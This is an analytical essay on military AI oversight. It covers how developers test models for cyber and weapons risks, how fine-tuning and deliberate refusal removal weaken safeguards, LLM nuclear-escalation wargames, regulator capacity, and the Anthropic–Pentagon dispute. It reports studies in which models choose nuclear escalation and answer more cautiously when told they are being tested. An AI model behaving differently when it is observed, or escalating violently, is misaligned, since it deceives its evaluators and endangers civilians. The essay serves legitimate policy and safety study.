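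Developers can try to anticipate the customer's changes before delivering a model. OpenAI did this in 2025 for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to release publicly. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training away the model's refusals, then making it as capable as possible in biology, using web browsing and tasks related to creating threats, and in cybersecurity, using hacking challenges. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields.

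This kind of test carries over to a fine-tuned version much better than an ordinary test does, because it already includes the kind of change a customer might make. Its weakness is that the testers have to match the customer's data and effort. OpenAI's researchers could plausibly do as well as a criminal group with downloaded weights, but they would find it harder to match an intelligence agency with years of classified records of real cyber operations.

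These experiments also suggest that compute is a bad measure of how much a modification matters. As a rough criterion, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 2.4 × 10^25 operations to train, the threshold is 8 × 10^24. A contractor could train the model to answer almost anything with far less compute than that. The criterion makes more sense for capability, because adding capability usually takes far more training than removing refusals.

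### The copies of Model A

Even for the public Model A, the developer's test results apply in full only until the next update. For the classified copy, the main thing to establish is that its weights are the same as Model A's. The developer can compute a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short string that would almost certainly differ if even one number in the file had changed, and the ministry can compare it with the hash of its own copy. This comparison reveals nothing about what the ministry does with the model. It fails if engineers have compressed the weights to run on the ministry's hardware, and someone would then have to repeat a sample of the tests.

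If the hashes match, the ministry can assume that its version has every dangerous ability testers found in the public one. Filters, monitoring and protection against theft need new tests on the classified network. Anthropic told the appeals court that the Pentagon has the opportunity to test models before deploying them, so these checks could be done then.

The copy fine-tuned on military data needs much more checking, because a hash comparison would only confirm that it differs from the public model. It probably still has the public model's dangerous abilities, since a customer is unlikely to pay for fine-tuning that makes the model less capable overall, but the developer would have to test again for abilities that the public version lacked. The developer would also have to rerun all the refusal and behaviour tests, including those on subjects the ministry never asked it to change, because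 the Alpaca experiment shows that refusals can weaken without anyone intending it.

Anthropic says that Claude Gov underwent "the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models. If the company ran the full set of tests on the fine-tuned weights, that largely solves the problem, because the public model's results don't need to carry over. But its announcement gives no results, and OpenAI's announcement of the GenAI.mil version lists safeguards without any scores. An outsider therefore can't tell whether either model's refusals on biological weapons are as strong as the public version's. The ministry could ask to see the results, and it would have to for Model B because there is no public version to compare.

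## Whether exemptions leave dangerous capabilities unassessed

If a ministry asked Model B's developer for test results, nobody outside the two organisations would necessarily find out. Critics of defence exemptions call such models "unassessed", a word that covers four different complaints:

- Nobody has tested the model for the capability.
- Somebody has, but the results are secret.
- Only the seller or the buyer has, and both have reasons to want the contract to go ahead.
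- The test answered a different question from the one that matters.

Each complaint needs its own evidence. A redacted contract page is good evidence of secrecy, but it tells us almost nothing about whether a test took place. The exemption also explains some of these problems better than others. Removing a legal duty can plausibly leave a model untested, or leave the testing to the buyer and seller. But a badly chosen test may have nothing to do with the exemption, because the civilian duty might not have required a better one.

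### Cyberattack and mass-casualty weapons

Developers test their public models for the capabilities that worry legislators most. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that the model was the company's first to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

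The same month, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It thought, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. In June, Anthropic had concluded that the earlier Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. That finding matters most if the weights are stolen or a defence version has looser safeguards.

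In most of these assessments, companies test the models they sell, although the UK's AI Security Institute has also tested an Anthropic model's hacking ability. The assessments also cover a limited range of subjects. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* mentions biological, chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities in connection with the company's safety framework, and California's SB 53 has a similar list. OpenAI may well test for other things, but neither list would require a developer to test whether its model can pick targets.

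### Intelligence and targeting

Khlaaf and colleagues describe this neglect and blame it on a preoccupation with weapons of mass destruction. They add that commercial models learn from personal data, which could help an army or its enemies compile target lists, and they find no method that reliably prevents this. If they are right, the public Model A may be useful for targeting before any army fine-tunes it.

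The paper's evidence is weaker than its argument. Its main example of harm is a group of Israeli targeting systems used in Gaza, including Gospel and Lavender, which it acknowledges are not foundation models. Its examples of foundation models are mostly sales pitches, such as a proposal to use the image generator DALL-E to help Pentagon computers "see" a battlefield. Because the paper analyses policies rather than developers' test suites, it can show that American rules didn't require targeting tests, but not that nobody ran one.

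*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) cites press reports that Israeli forces used foundation models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, which then helped to identify targets. A mistranslation can put the wrong person on a target list even if every later step works properly.

Some of the older claims have not held up well. In 2024, Khlaaf and colleagues called the weapons risks hypothetical, which is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2026. Both papers also state that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data. That is hard to maintain without qualification when a model can find previously unknown software flaws, though this ability is no evidence that the model would recognise an improvised ambulance. The 2025 paper also cites poor accuracy in Arabic, but developers have since replaced the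 models tested, so someone would have to measure it again. The criticism of compute thresholds has held up better, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below California's threshold.

### Risk thresholds and the wrong test

Khlaaf and West's main argument in their 2025 paper, which doesn't depend on any particular model, is that AI companies have weakened the standards defence engineers normally apply by writing their own risk thresholds without attaching numbers. They argue that talk of an arms race with China has helped the companies do this. A risk threshold is the level of risk above which somebody has to act. Khlaaf and West take the idea from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, engineers should measure risks and society should decide which to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about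 100 deaths a year per million people. AI companies instead define their thresholds in terms such as "large-scale catastrophe".

A capability test measures what a model can do at its best, while a military acceptance test measures how often a particular system fails at a particular job in the conditions where soldiers will use it. Khlaaf and West illustrate acceptance testing with safety integrity levels, an engineering scale for how often a protective function may fail when needed. Level 2 allows failure on 0.1% to 1% of occasions, and level 4 on 0.001% to 0.01%.

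The number of trials needed is quite different from what AI testers are used to. If a system passes N independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below p when:

(1 − p)^N ≤ 0.05, which gives N ≈ 3 / p

Showing that a failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. The trials also have to resemble real use, which is difficult to arrange for a future war.

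This is a convincing case that a high score on a general benchmark doesn't make a model fit for targeting. It is less clear that any ministry has treated such a score as sufficient. Khlaaf and West's evidence is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group set up to decide how to evaluate foundation models. By their account, it adopted capability tests and was then replaced by a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation", with few details of how that unit would test anything. The lack of published detail is at least as much evidence of secrecy as of bad testing. The paper also rejects human performance as a benchmark, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. But a commander choosing between a model and a human analyst, both fallible, would probably still want to know how they compare.

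### Crisis simulations

Campaign planning is easier for outsiders to study because simulating a crisis requires no classified data. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues that had five off-the-shelf models act as military or foreign policy decision-makers. All five escalated at first. The models chose peaceful actions more often, but most occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones.

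In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action that did not have to match it. Claude Sonnet 4 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one.

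These rates come from only 14 appearances per model. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the scenarios' other details. The simulation also sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to represent accidents, which is how both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars happened.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result. In their first two games, the models set their own goals and found ways to avoid war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. In the third, that side had the explicit objective of settling a border dispute on its own terms, and the game went nuclear. League and Dawson suspect that the game's objectives matter more than the models' dispositions, but they played each version only a few times and, unlike Payne, let the models write their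 own moves. They quote Payne's rate of tactical nuclear use as 95%, but in Payne's overview of the results, that figure is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts.

The largest of these studies is a benchmark from Scale AI, a company with national security customers, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models, varying the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios:

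- models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, but actual use in under 2%
- a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of prompts
- for 24% of prompts, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others
- the average rate of nuclear choices was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States

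Single multiple-choice questions don't closely resemble staff work, and Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison. Some differences between countries may also reflect real doctrine. The instability is harder to dismiss, because a model that gives different answers about nuclear threats when asked again is not much use as an adviser. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) cautions that even testing a model by its recommended methods wouldn't make the model ready to inform national security decisions.

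The language a model reasons in can also affect its recommendations. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran every game in English. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of the paper's results, some models recommend a strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese.

Telling a model that it is being tested can change its answers, which is a problem for both civilian and military testers. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026), twenty models rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, across 32 combinations of facts such as likely success and civilian deaths. Adding one sentence that told the model it was being tested for alignment with human values cut the average from about 21 to 7. Every model's score fell, one from 27 to almost zero. The models gave less weight to the chance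 of success but did not clearly give more to civilian deaths. The sentence was unusually blunt, and Chupilkin doesn't claim that the models were deceiving anyone. Still, a ministry that tested its version in an obvious test setting could find it much less willing to go to war than its officers would when they used it.

All of these experiments used general models without a military configuration. Jensen and colleagues write that a system with its own prompts, documents and tools needs a separate evaluation. In *Position*, Matlin (2026) would bar wargames run with language models from informing doctrine or crisis response without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the use is safe. For now, Matlin would use such games only to expose failures.

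### Who has assessed what

Models A and B are imaginary, so the table uses OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models in place of Model A, and Claude Gov in place of Model A's defence-tuned copy. "Known" means that a named source gives a finding for that version. "Partly known" means that a finding applies only in part, or that a source describes testing without giving results. "Unknown" means only that none of the sources discussed so far settles the matter, though an armed force may have an unpublished answer.

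| Capability | Public Model A | Classified copy | Defence-tuned copy | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Known: OpenAI, Anthropic, AI Security Institute | Partly known: same weights, but different tools and access (OpenAI) | Partly known: the Claude Gov announcement mentions safety testing but gives no results | Unknown |
| Mass-casualty weapons | Known: Anthropic | Partly known: same weights, but classified documents could add knowledge (O'Brien and colleagues) | Partly known: as for cyberattack | Unknown |
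| Target identification | Partly known: no seller's test for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight (Anthropic's complaint) | Partly known: same statement; buyer's tests unknown | Partly known: same statement, which includes Claude Gov | Unknown |
| Campaign planning and escalation | Partly known: Payne, Jensen and colleagues, Chupilkin | Unknown: needs its own test (Jensen and colleagues) | Unknown: same reason | Unknown |
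| Conventional weapon design | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

For cyberattack and mass-casualty weapons, less is known the more the model differs from the public version, as one would expect if exemptions were part of the problem. The other rows have gaps even for the public model. Ending the exemption wouldn't fill those gaps unless legislators also changed what developers have to test.

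### Tests behind closed doors

Supporters of exemptions can reasonably reply that militaries may assess models without publishing the results. An army has a strong reason to find out whether a tool works before relying on it. The Pentagon's AI contracts called for performance reports, and the National Security Agency checks the security of GenAI.mil. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires member states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law, though it doesn't require them to publish the result. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

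The Pentagon's own testing is a good answer to the complaint that nobody tests exempted models, but a weaker answer to the complaint that the testing isn't independent. The Pentagon is checking its own purchase, and the rigor of those checks depends partly on its test office's capacity. A legal review may also miss an intelligence assistant that lawyers don't regard as a weapon, means or method of warfare.

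The reply is weakest where the army and the public need to know different things about a model. An acceptance test can establish that Model B summarises intercepted messages accurately, and a legal review can establish that officers may lawfully use it. Neither has to cover whether a thief could use the weights to make a pathogen. Model B could therefore pass demanding military tests without being assessed for the risk that civilian law is meant to control.

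### What an outsider could check

Anyone with access to the public Model A can repeat some of the published experiments. Jensen and colleagues have released their scenarios, prompts and responses, so a researcher could test whether a newer version is steadier. Outsiders can learn little about the military copies this way, and depend on what the ministry or developer discloses.

The ministry could make a useful disclosure without releasing any scores, by stating which version of the model it tested, when, for which capabilities, who ran the tests, whether they removed the model's refusals, and whether the prompts made it obvious that the model was being tested. An outsider could then tell whether a test was never run or was kept secret, and whether anyone independent took part. Court cases and information requests can show that a contract called for testing, as The Intercept's documents do,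 but not that the testing was any good. Checking the failure rates, or confirming that the tested weights are the ones in use, would require someone with security clearance and access to both the test records and the weights. An outsider could not begin any of these checks on Model B without knowing that the model exists.

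## Whether civilian regulators are competent to assess defence-relevant models

Even with security clearance and a copy of Model B's weights, a civilian official might not know how to get a reluctant model to show its abilities, or which of its mistakes would matter in a war. Competence here covers at least five things, and a body can have some of them without the others:

- skill in testing what models can do
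- knowledge of military tasks, such as how an air force chooses targets
- access to classified information about adversaries, tools and plans
- enough staff and computing power to keep up with new and altered models
- independence from the armed force that wants to use the model

People who call civilian regulators incompetent usually mean that the regulators lack military knowledge and access to secrets. They could be right, and so could those who distrust military testing, who more often worry about whether the testers are skilled and independent.

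### The argument for exemption

The argument from competence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The risk of a defence use depends on the mission.
2. Civilian bodies can't see the mission.
3. Without that knowledge they will make mistaken rules, which will cost lives or weaken deterrence.
4. Civilian bodies should therefore leave defence models alone.

The first premise is convincing for decisions about whether to use a model. A warning system that misses one incoming drone in twenty might be unacceptable at an airport but a great improvement for a ship's crew that misses one in five. The premise is much less convincing when the risk is theft, because stolen weights are dangerous whatever the army wanted them for.

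The second premise is often true today, but governments could change that. Civilians can get clearance, as nuclear safety inspectors at weapons sites do. The premise probably fits the EU best, because a defence ministry might reasonably hesitate to show war plans to officials in Brussels.

The third premise is the hardest to assess because soldiers may die if a regulator holds up a good missile-warning tool for six months, or if a military tester approves a tool that confuses friendly vehicles with enemy ones. The harm from regulation also depends on the regulator's powers, since a duty to test and report causes less delay than a duty to wait for approval. Even without delay, a published test could weaken deterrence by showing an adversary where a system fails.

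An exemption may not prevent these costs anyway, according to Cheverton (2025), in *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published the paper with sponsorship from PrimerAI, an AI company that sells to defence customers. Cheverton calls the boundaries of exemptions "porous" and describes three ways that civilian rules could affect armed forces indirectly:

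- They shape the market. Duties on general-purpose models could change which models an army can buy, and limits on police surveillance tools could make similar tools dearer for intelligence agencies by shrinking the number of buyers.
- Courts interpret them. The laws of war cover operations, but a ruling on a civilian law could affect contractual or criminal liability in the rest of a defence ministry's work.
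- They add cost or risk. Privacy and copyright rules could restrict training data, and a register that lists the commercial model underneath a secret tool could help an adversary who gains access to it.

These examples are mostly hypothetical, but they support the premise that civilian rules can harm defence. They support the conclusion much less well. Cheverton wants defence officials to help write civilian rules rather than rely on exemptions, and to adopt civilian standards and safety tools where possible, partly because military and civilian users of AI may have to share airspace. That advice would make little sense if civilians had nothing useful to offer.

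### Four bodies compared

Three civilian bodies already test advanced models or supervise their developers. The European AI Office enforces the EU's rules for AI models, and the UK's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies. The third is the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the department recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Pentagon's nearest equivalent is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which judges whether new weapons work before troops receive them.

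#### Testing skill

The UK institute has the best public record. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's testers got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. DSIT, its parent department, puts the number of models tested at more than 30.

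The US centre employs some of the best technical people in Washington, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. But the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for their recent models list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from the US centre. This may be mostly because the US centre shares less of what it finds.

More than 40 people work in the European AI Office's safety unit, and most have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Pisonero Hernández reports this in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, citing a Commission reply to a member of the European Parliament. A panel of 60 outside experts also advises the office.

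The usefulness of this skill depends partly on access to models. In April 2026, the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, although it had no legal right to access the model. The EU office gained such a right in August. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand access to a model, order changes and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

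#### Staff, money and computing power

The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. In October 2026 the UK government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

The US centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A loan spread over two years brought the total to about $15 million in fiscal 2026. Transformer reports that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff as the US centre. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the centre would need up to $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the Trump administration's AI plan. Just under $6 million of that would go to computing,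 so the largest expense would be staff. The administration asked Congress to increase the centre's funding to $28 million for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026).

The EU office has more than 140 staff, but many work on other parts of its remit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the two units that handle compliance and the risks of the most advanced models, with about 40 more posts due in 2027, which would bring the total to about 111. The research group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Commission's reply to the member of parliament gave no budget for the office.

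Regulators have difficulty recruiting because AI companies pay much more. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found EU posts advertised at $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven figures. The UK institute pays staff below senior leadership up to £145,000, though some of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there.

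In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's test office to shrink from 82 civilians and 12 military staff to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader (The Washington Times, 2025). He also ended most of its contractor support and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The order stopped the work that the Institute for Defense Analyses, a Pentagon-funded think tank, did for the office (CBS News, *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*). According to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), the office's budget was cut by almost 80% and its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Since the office had only 82 civilians when the order was given, many of those posts appear to have been vacant already.

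The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in June 2026 that the cuts had reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee tests of 173 weapon systems. That is nearly four systems for each remaining post. Some officers now cover types of warfare in which they lack expertise, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The testing office seems unlikely to have many people to spare for learning how to test language models.

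#### Military knowledge and secrets

The US centre gets much of its military knowledge from other agencies. Its mandate, described in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* by its parent body, NIST, covers "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks. But it leads a taskforce with experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Security Agency (NSA). More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026, according to NIST. The UK institute recruits from the intelligence agencies, and its interim director was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. It shares some unpublished findings with parts of government.

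These links are mostly useful for studying cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Neither the US centre's mandate nor the UK institute's list of research areas mentions choosing military targets. The Pentagon test office knows much more than either body about weapons in use, and it works inside the department that holds the classified information.

#### Independence

The EU office has the most independence from any army. The UK institute is part of the same government as the armed forces, but in a different department.

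The US centre has become less independent. In June 2026, a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. ABC News then carried an Associated Press story that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think the move could bring the centre influence and money. Because the president commands the armed forces, a centre that answers to the White House is also closer to the military user.

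The Pentagon test office is separate from the services whose weapons it tests, but the defence secretary controls its staffing. Hegseth said the office hindered "our ability to rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems to the warfighter", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Supporters of exemption also complain about delay, but Hegseth was criticising a military office that had all the context it needed. Independent testing may therefore cause delay whether civilians or the military do it.

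Former officials disagree about the damage from halving the staff of the Pentagon's testing-oversight office. Some told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Pentagon risked losing critical independent oversight. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), others thought second opinions might get worse but safety might not suffer, since the services still run their own tests. GAO's later findings support the worry about second opinions. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), GAO also warned that the office might not keep up with the drive to field weapons faster.

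| Part of competence | European AI Office | US centre | UK institute | Pentagon test office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Growing, strongest in cybersecurity | Strong but small | Best public record | Strong on weapons, unclear on general-purpose models |
| Military tasks | Little sign of it | Borrowed from other agencies | Some, through intelligence and security staff | Strong, but thinner since 2025 |
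| Classified information | Depends on member states | Through partner agencies | Through work with security agencies | Direct |
| Staff and computing | Moderate and growing | Weak | Strong | Weak for its workload |
| Independence from the user | High | Declining | Moderate | Separate from the services, but under the defence secretary |

None of the four alone could assess every aspect of Model B. Whether this justifies an exemption depends on how much of the assessment requires knowledge that civilians lack.

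### Testing a hacker and testing a target-spotter

The main reply to the argument for exemption is that finding out what a model can do takes less knowledge of the mission than deciding how to use it. To test hacking, for example, testers build a network, tell the model to break in and measure how far it gets. The UK institute uses a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. Testers need to understand networks and models, but not any country's war plans. Whether an exploit works is as relevant to an army as to a bank.

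Civilian testers have also tracked how quickly this ability grows. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the length of some cyber tasks that models can complete alone doubles about every eight months. If that pace holds, the length will grow eightfold in two years, so a regulator needs enough staff to repeat its tests often.

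The reply has limits even here, because a company network differs from an air-defence network, and a model that fails a civilian test might succeed if given a military hacking unit's secret exploits. The NSA, which has a classified benchmark, is better placed to check that.

Tests for chemical and biological weapons need more specialist knowledge, but civilian bodies can borrow or buy it. IFP expects the US centre to develop such tests with the Energy or Homeland Security departments. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (October 2026) reported that Scale AI had produced DualChem, a test to help agencies judge how risky models are in chemistry.

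Target identification is harder for civilians to test, because the meaning of a score depends on where the army uses the model. Suppose a model flags military vehicles in drone footage. It catches a share *h* of the military vehicles and wrongly flags a share *f* of the civilian ones. With *M* military and *C* civilian vehicles in view, the share of its flags that are correct is:

hM / (hM + fC)

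If *h* is 90% and *f* is 5%, then near a front line with 500 military and 500 civilian vehicles, the model flags 450 military vehicles and 25 civilian ones, so about 95% of its flags are correct. In a city with 20 military vehicles and 980 civilian ones, it flags 18 military vehicles and 49 civilian ones, so only about 27% are correct. A civilian laboratory could measure both rates perfectly and still not know whether the model was fit to use. It would also need to know where the army planned to send it, how the enemy disguises its vehicles, and what an officer checks before firing, some of which is secret.

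Civilians could still find serious faults in the model. They could test it on footage from forests, deserts and cities to see whether the two rates change, which requires varied footage and testing skill but no battle plan. A civilian body can therefore do most of the assessment for hacking. For targeting, it can show that a model is unreliable but can't approve it for a particular mission.

### Involving AI researchers in military rules

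Military testers can miss faults of this kind too. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that AI researchers should help make and apply the rules for weapons that use modern AI, at every stage. The team is mostly from Harvard, but Lushenko works at the US Army War College. They report that militaries around the world have voiced concern that they lack the AI expertise to update their doctrine and rules, and that defence officials led early efforts at regulation with little scientific input.

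In one of their examples, a developer trains a weapon on many climates but tests it only in temperate parts of Europe. Each round of adjustments may improve its scores there while making it worse in the tropics. The model's reasoning is hard to inspect, so the army might not notice until a war. People with security clearance and knowledge of the mission wouldn't find the problem unless somebody also understood how trained models fail in unfamiliar conditions.

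Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose closer oversight of any military system that meets two criteria. It must depend on machine learning in a way that creates risks particular to AI, such as misidentifying targets or getting worse after deployment. It must also have some autonomy in helping to select targets or apply force, or in advising on either, even if a person makes the final decision. They prefer this to existing definitions of autonomous weapons. One influential definition covers only systems that expand their own abilities beyond human expectations, which leaves out nearly everything in use. Critics say the American definition is so broad that it could include naval mines.

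If the ministry used Model B to turn intercepted messages into suggested targets, the system would probably meet both criteria, but it wouldn't meet the second if the ministry used the same model to schedule lorry repairs. The proposal therefore still depends partly on purpose, and it would do little about the theft of a model used only for repairs. It would help more with the work civilian regulators are weakest at, because it would bring together people who understand models and people who understand targeting.

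The researchers want to prevent battlefield failures, but they also have an interest in protecting AI research from publication bans, travel restrictions and military secrecy. These aims could conflict, because a researcher who gets enough access to judge a real targeting model may not be free to publish the results.

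## Who has the legitimate authority to set limits on military AI

Security clearances and a bigger budget could make a civilian regulator much better at judging military AI, but they wouldn't give it the right to tell an army what to do. Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that others have reason to treat as binding even when they think those decisions are mistaken. A new minister who knows almost nothing about missiles may have the power to order a battery to fire, while a retired air marshal who knows more about missile defence than anyone in government does not.

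A regulator may have no standing to overrule a defence minister, even if its testers are excellent, and an army's expertise doesn't by itself entitle it to endanger other people.

### Where the authority might come from

Constitutions and treaties divide power among public bodies, but they offer little guidance on a private company that supplies the army. The US Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief but gives Congress the power to declare war, raise armies and make rules for the armed forces. Germany's highest court ruled in 1994 that the government needs parliament's approval before it sends troops into armed operations abroad. The EU Treaty leaves national security to the member states, so a Commission official would have a weak legal basis for ordering a ministry to change its model, however good the reasons were.

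Elections are another source of legitimate authority, because the military chain of command leads up to a government that voters can remove. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, places accountability for AI in this chain. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under President Biden, approves of that part in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, a pair of essays he and Nguyen wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations. He notes that experts from both parties have argued for it for years. The chain works well for decisions that somebody in it makes, such as whether to strike a bridge, but less well for events that nobody ordered.

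Voters can't follow most of what an army does between elections, so legislators question ministers and control the budget, and courts hear claims from people who think the government has wronged them. Legislators and courts both need to be able to find out what happened.

People whom a decision puts at risk also have some claim to a say in it. Political philosophers call the strong version of this idea the all-affected principle. Taken literally, it would give an enemy's population a vote on the air defences it faces, which no state would accept. A weaker version requires only that somebody protect these people's interests and justify the risk to them. The laws of war already do something like this, since they give enemy civilians no vote on targeting but forbid armies to attack them deliberately.

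### The case for leaving defence to defence ministries

The case for letting defence authorities set the limits relies mainly on constitutions and elections. If a regulator could forbid a tool that the army needed, voters angry about a defeat could not remove the official responsible. That would make the decision less democratic, even if the regulator had better engineers.

American courts have often accepted a version of this reasoning. In the leading case, *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), Thomas Egan lost his job as a labourer at a submarine refit facility after the Navy refused him a security clearance. A civilian board that hears federal employees' appeals wanted to examine whether the refusal was justified, but the Supreme Court ruled five to three that it had no authority to do so. Deciding on a clearance means predicting how someone will behave, and the Court thought an outside,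 non-expert body was badly placed to decide how much risk the Navy should accept. The Court also traced the power to protect secrets to the president's role as commander-in-chief, so its ruling rests on both competence and legitimacy.

*Egan* supports the defence case less broadly than its frequent citation might suggest. The Court said that judges are reluctant to intervene unless Congress has specifically provided otherwise, so a legislature can order outside review. The case also concerned whom the Navy must trust with its secrets, and didn't decide what risks the Navy may impose on third parties.

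Deference also has critics among former judges. Foretek (2026), in *Ex-Judges Say Anthropic Case Doesn't Merit Court Deference*, reported that nearly 150 of them had told a federal appeals court that it shouldn't defer to the executive simply because the executive invokes national security.

### Secret agencies and opaque models

Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI weakens the accountability that such deference depends on. One black box is the national security agency, whose work is secret, and the other is the AI system, whose reasoning even its users may not understand. Each problem is familiar, but Deeks thinks they are worse together because the usual remedy for secrecy is to give a few trusted outsiders access, and they may find that nobody at the agency can explain the decision.

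Suppose an intelligence agency uses a model to pick out suspicious houses from intercepted messages, and an air strike on one of them kills a family. A legislative committee with security clearance can get the file and ask the analyst why the house was chosen. But if the model chose it, the file may contain a score, and the analyst may only be able to say that the score was high. The agency's own lawyers and commanders would have the same difficulty getting an explanation. This is a problem for the defence case, which assumes that people in the chain of command can answer to those above them.

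A defence official could fairly object that human judgement is opaque too, since analysts act on hunches and invent reasons later. Engineers can rerun a model on thousands of old cases and count its mistakes, but this helps with oversight only if someone runs those tests and the legislature learns the results.

Deeks doesn't conclude that agencies should stop using AI. She has suggested, as one model for legislation, the US law on covert action, which requires the president to approve an operation and inform Congress's intelligence committees. Her argument therefore supports stronger democratic oversight of defence more than it supports putting a civilian product regulator in charge, since a regulator without clearance still couldn't see classified information.

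### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who could set limits on military uses of a commercial model. Much of the public record of the dispute comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, ruled mostly for Anthropic but recorded nearly all the background facts as undisputed.

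#### Two limits and one demand

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's usage policy for military customers allowed the agencies to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. For a while they caused no trouble. The Pentagon granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it a contract in July 2025. Google, xAI and OpenAI received similar contracts.

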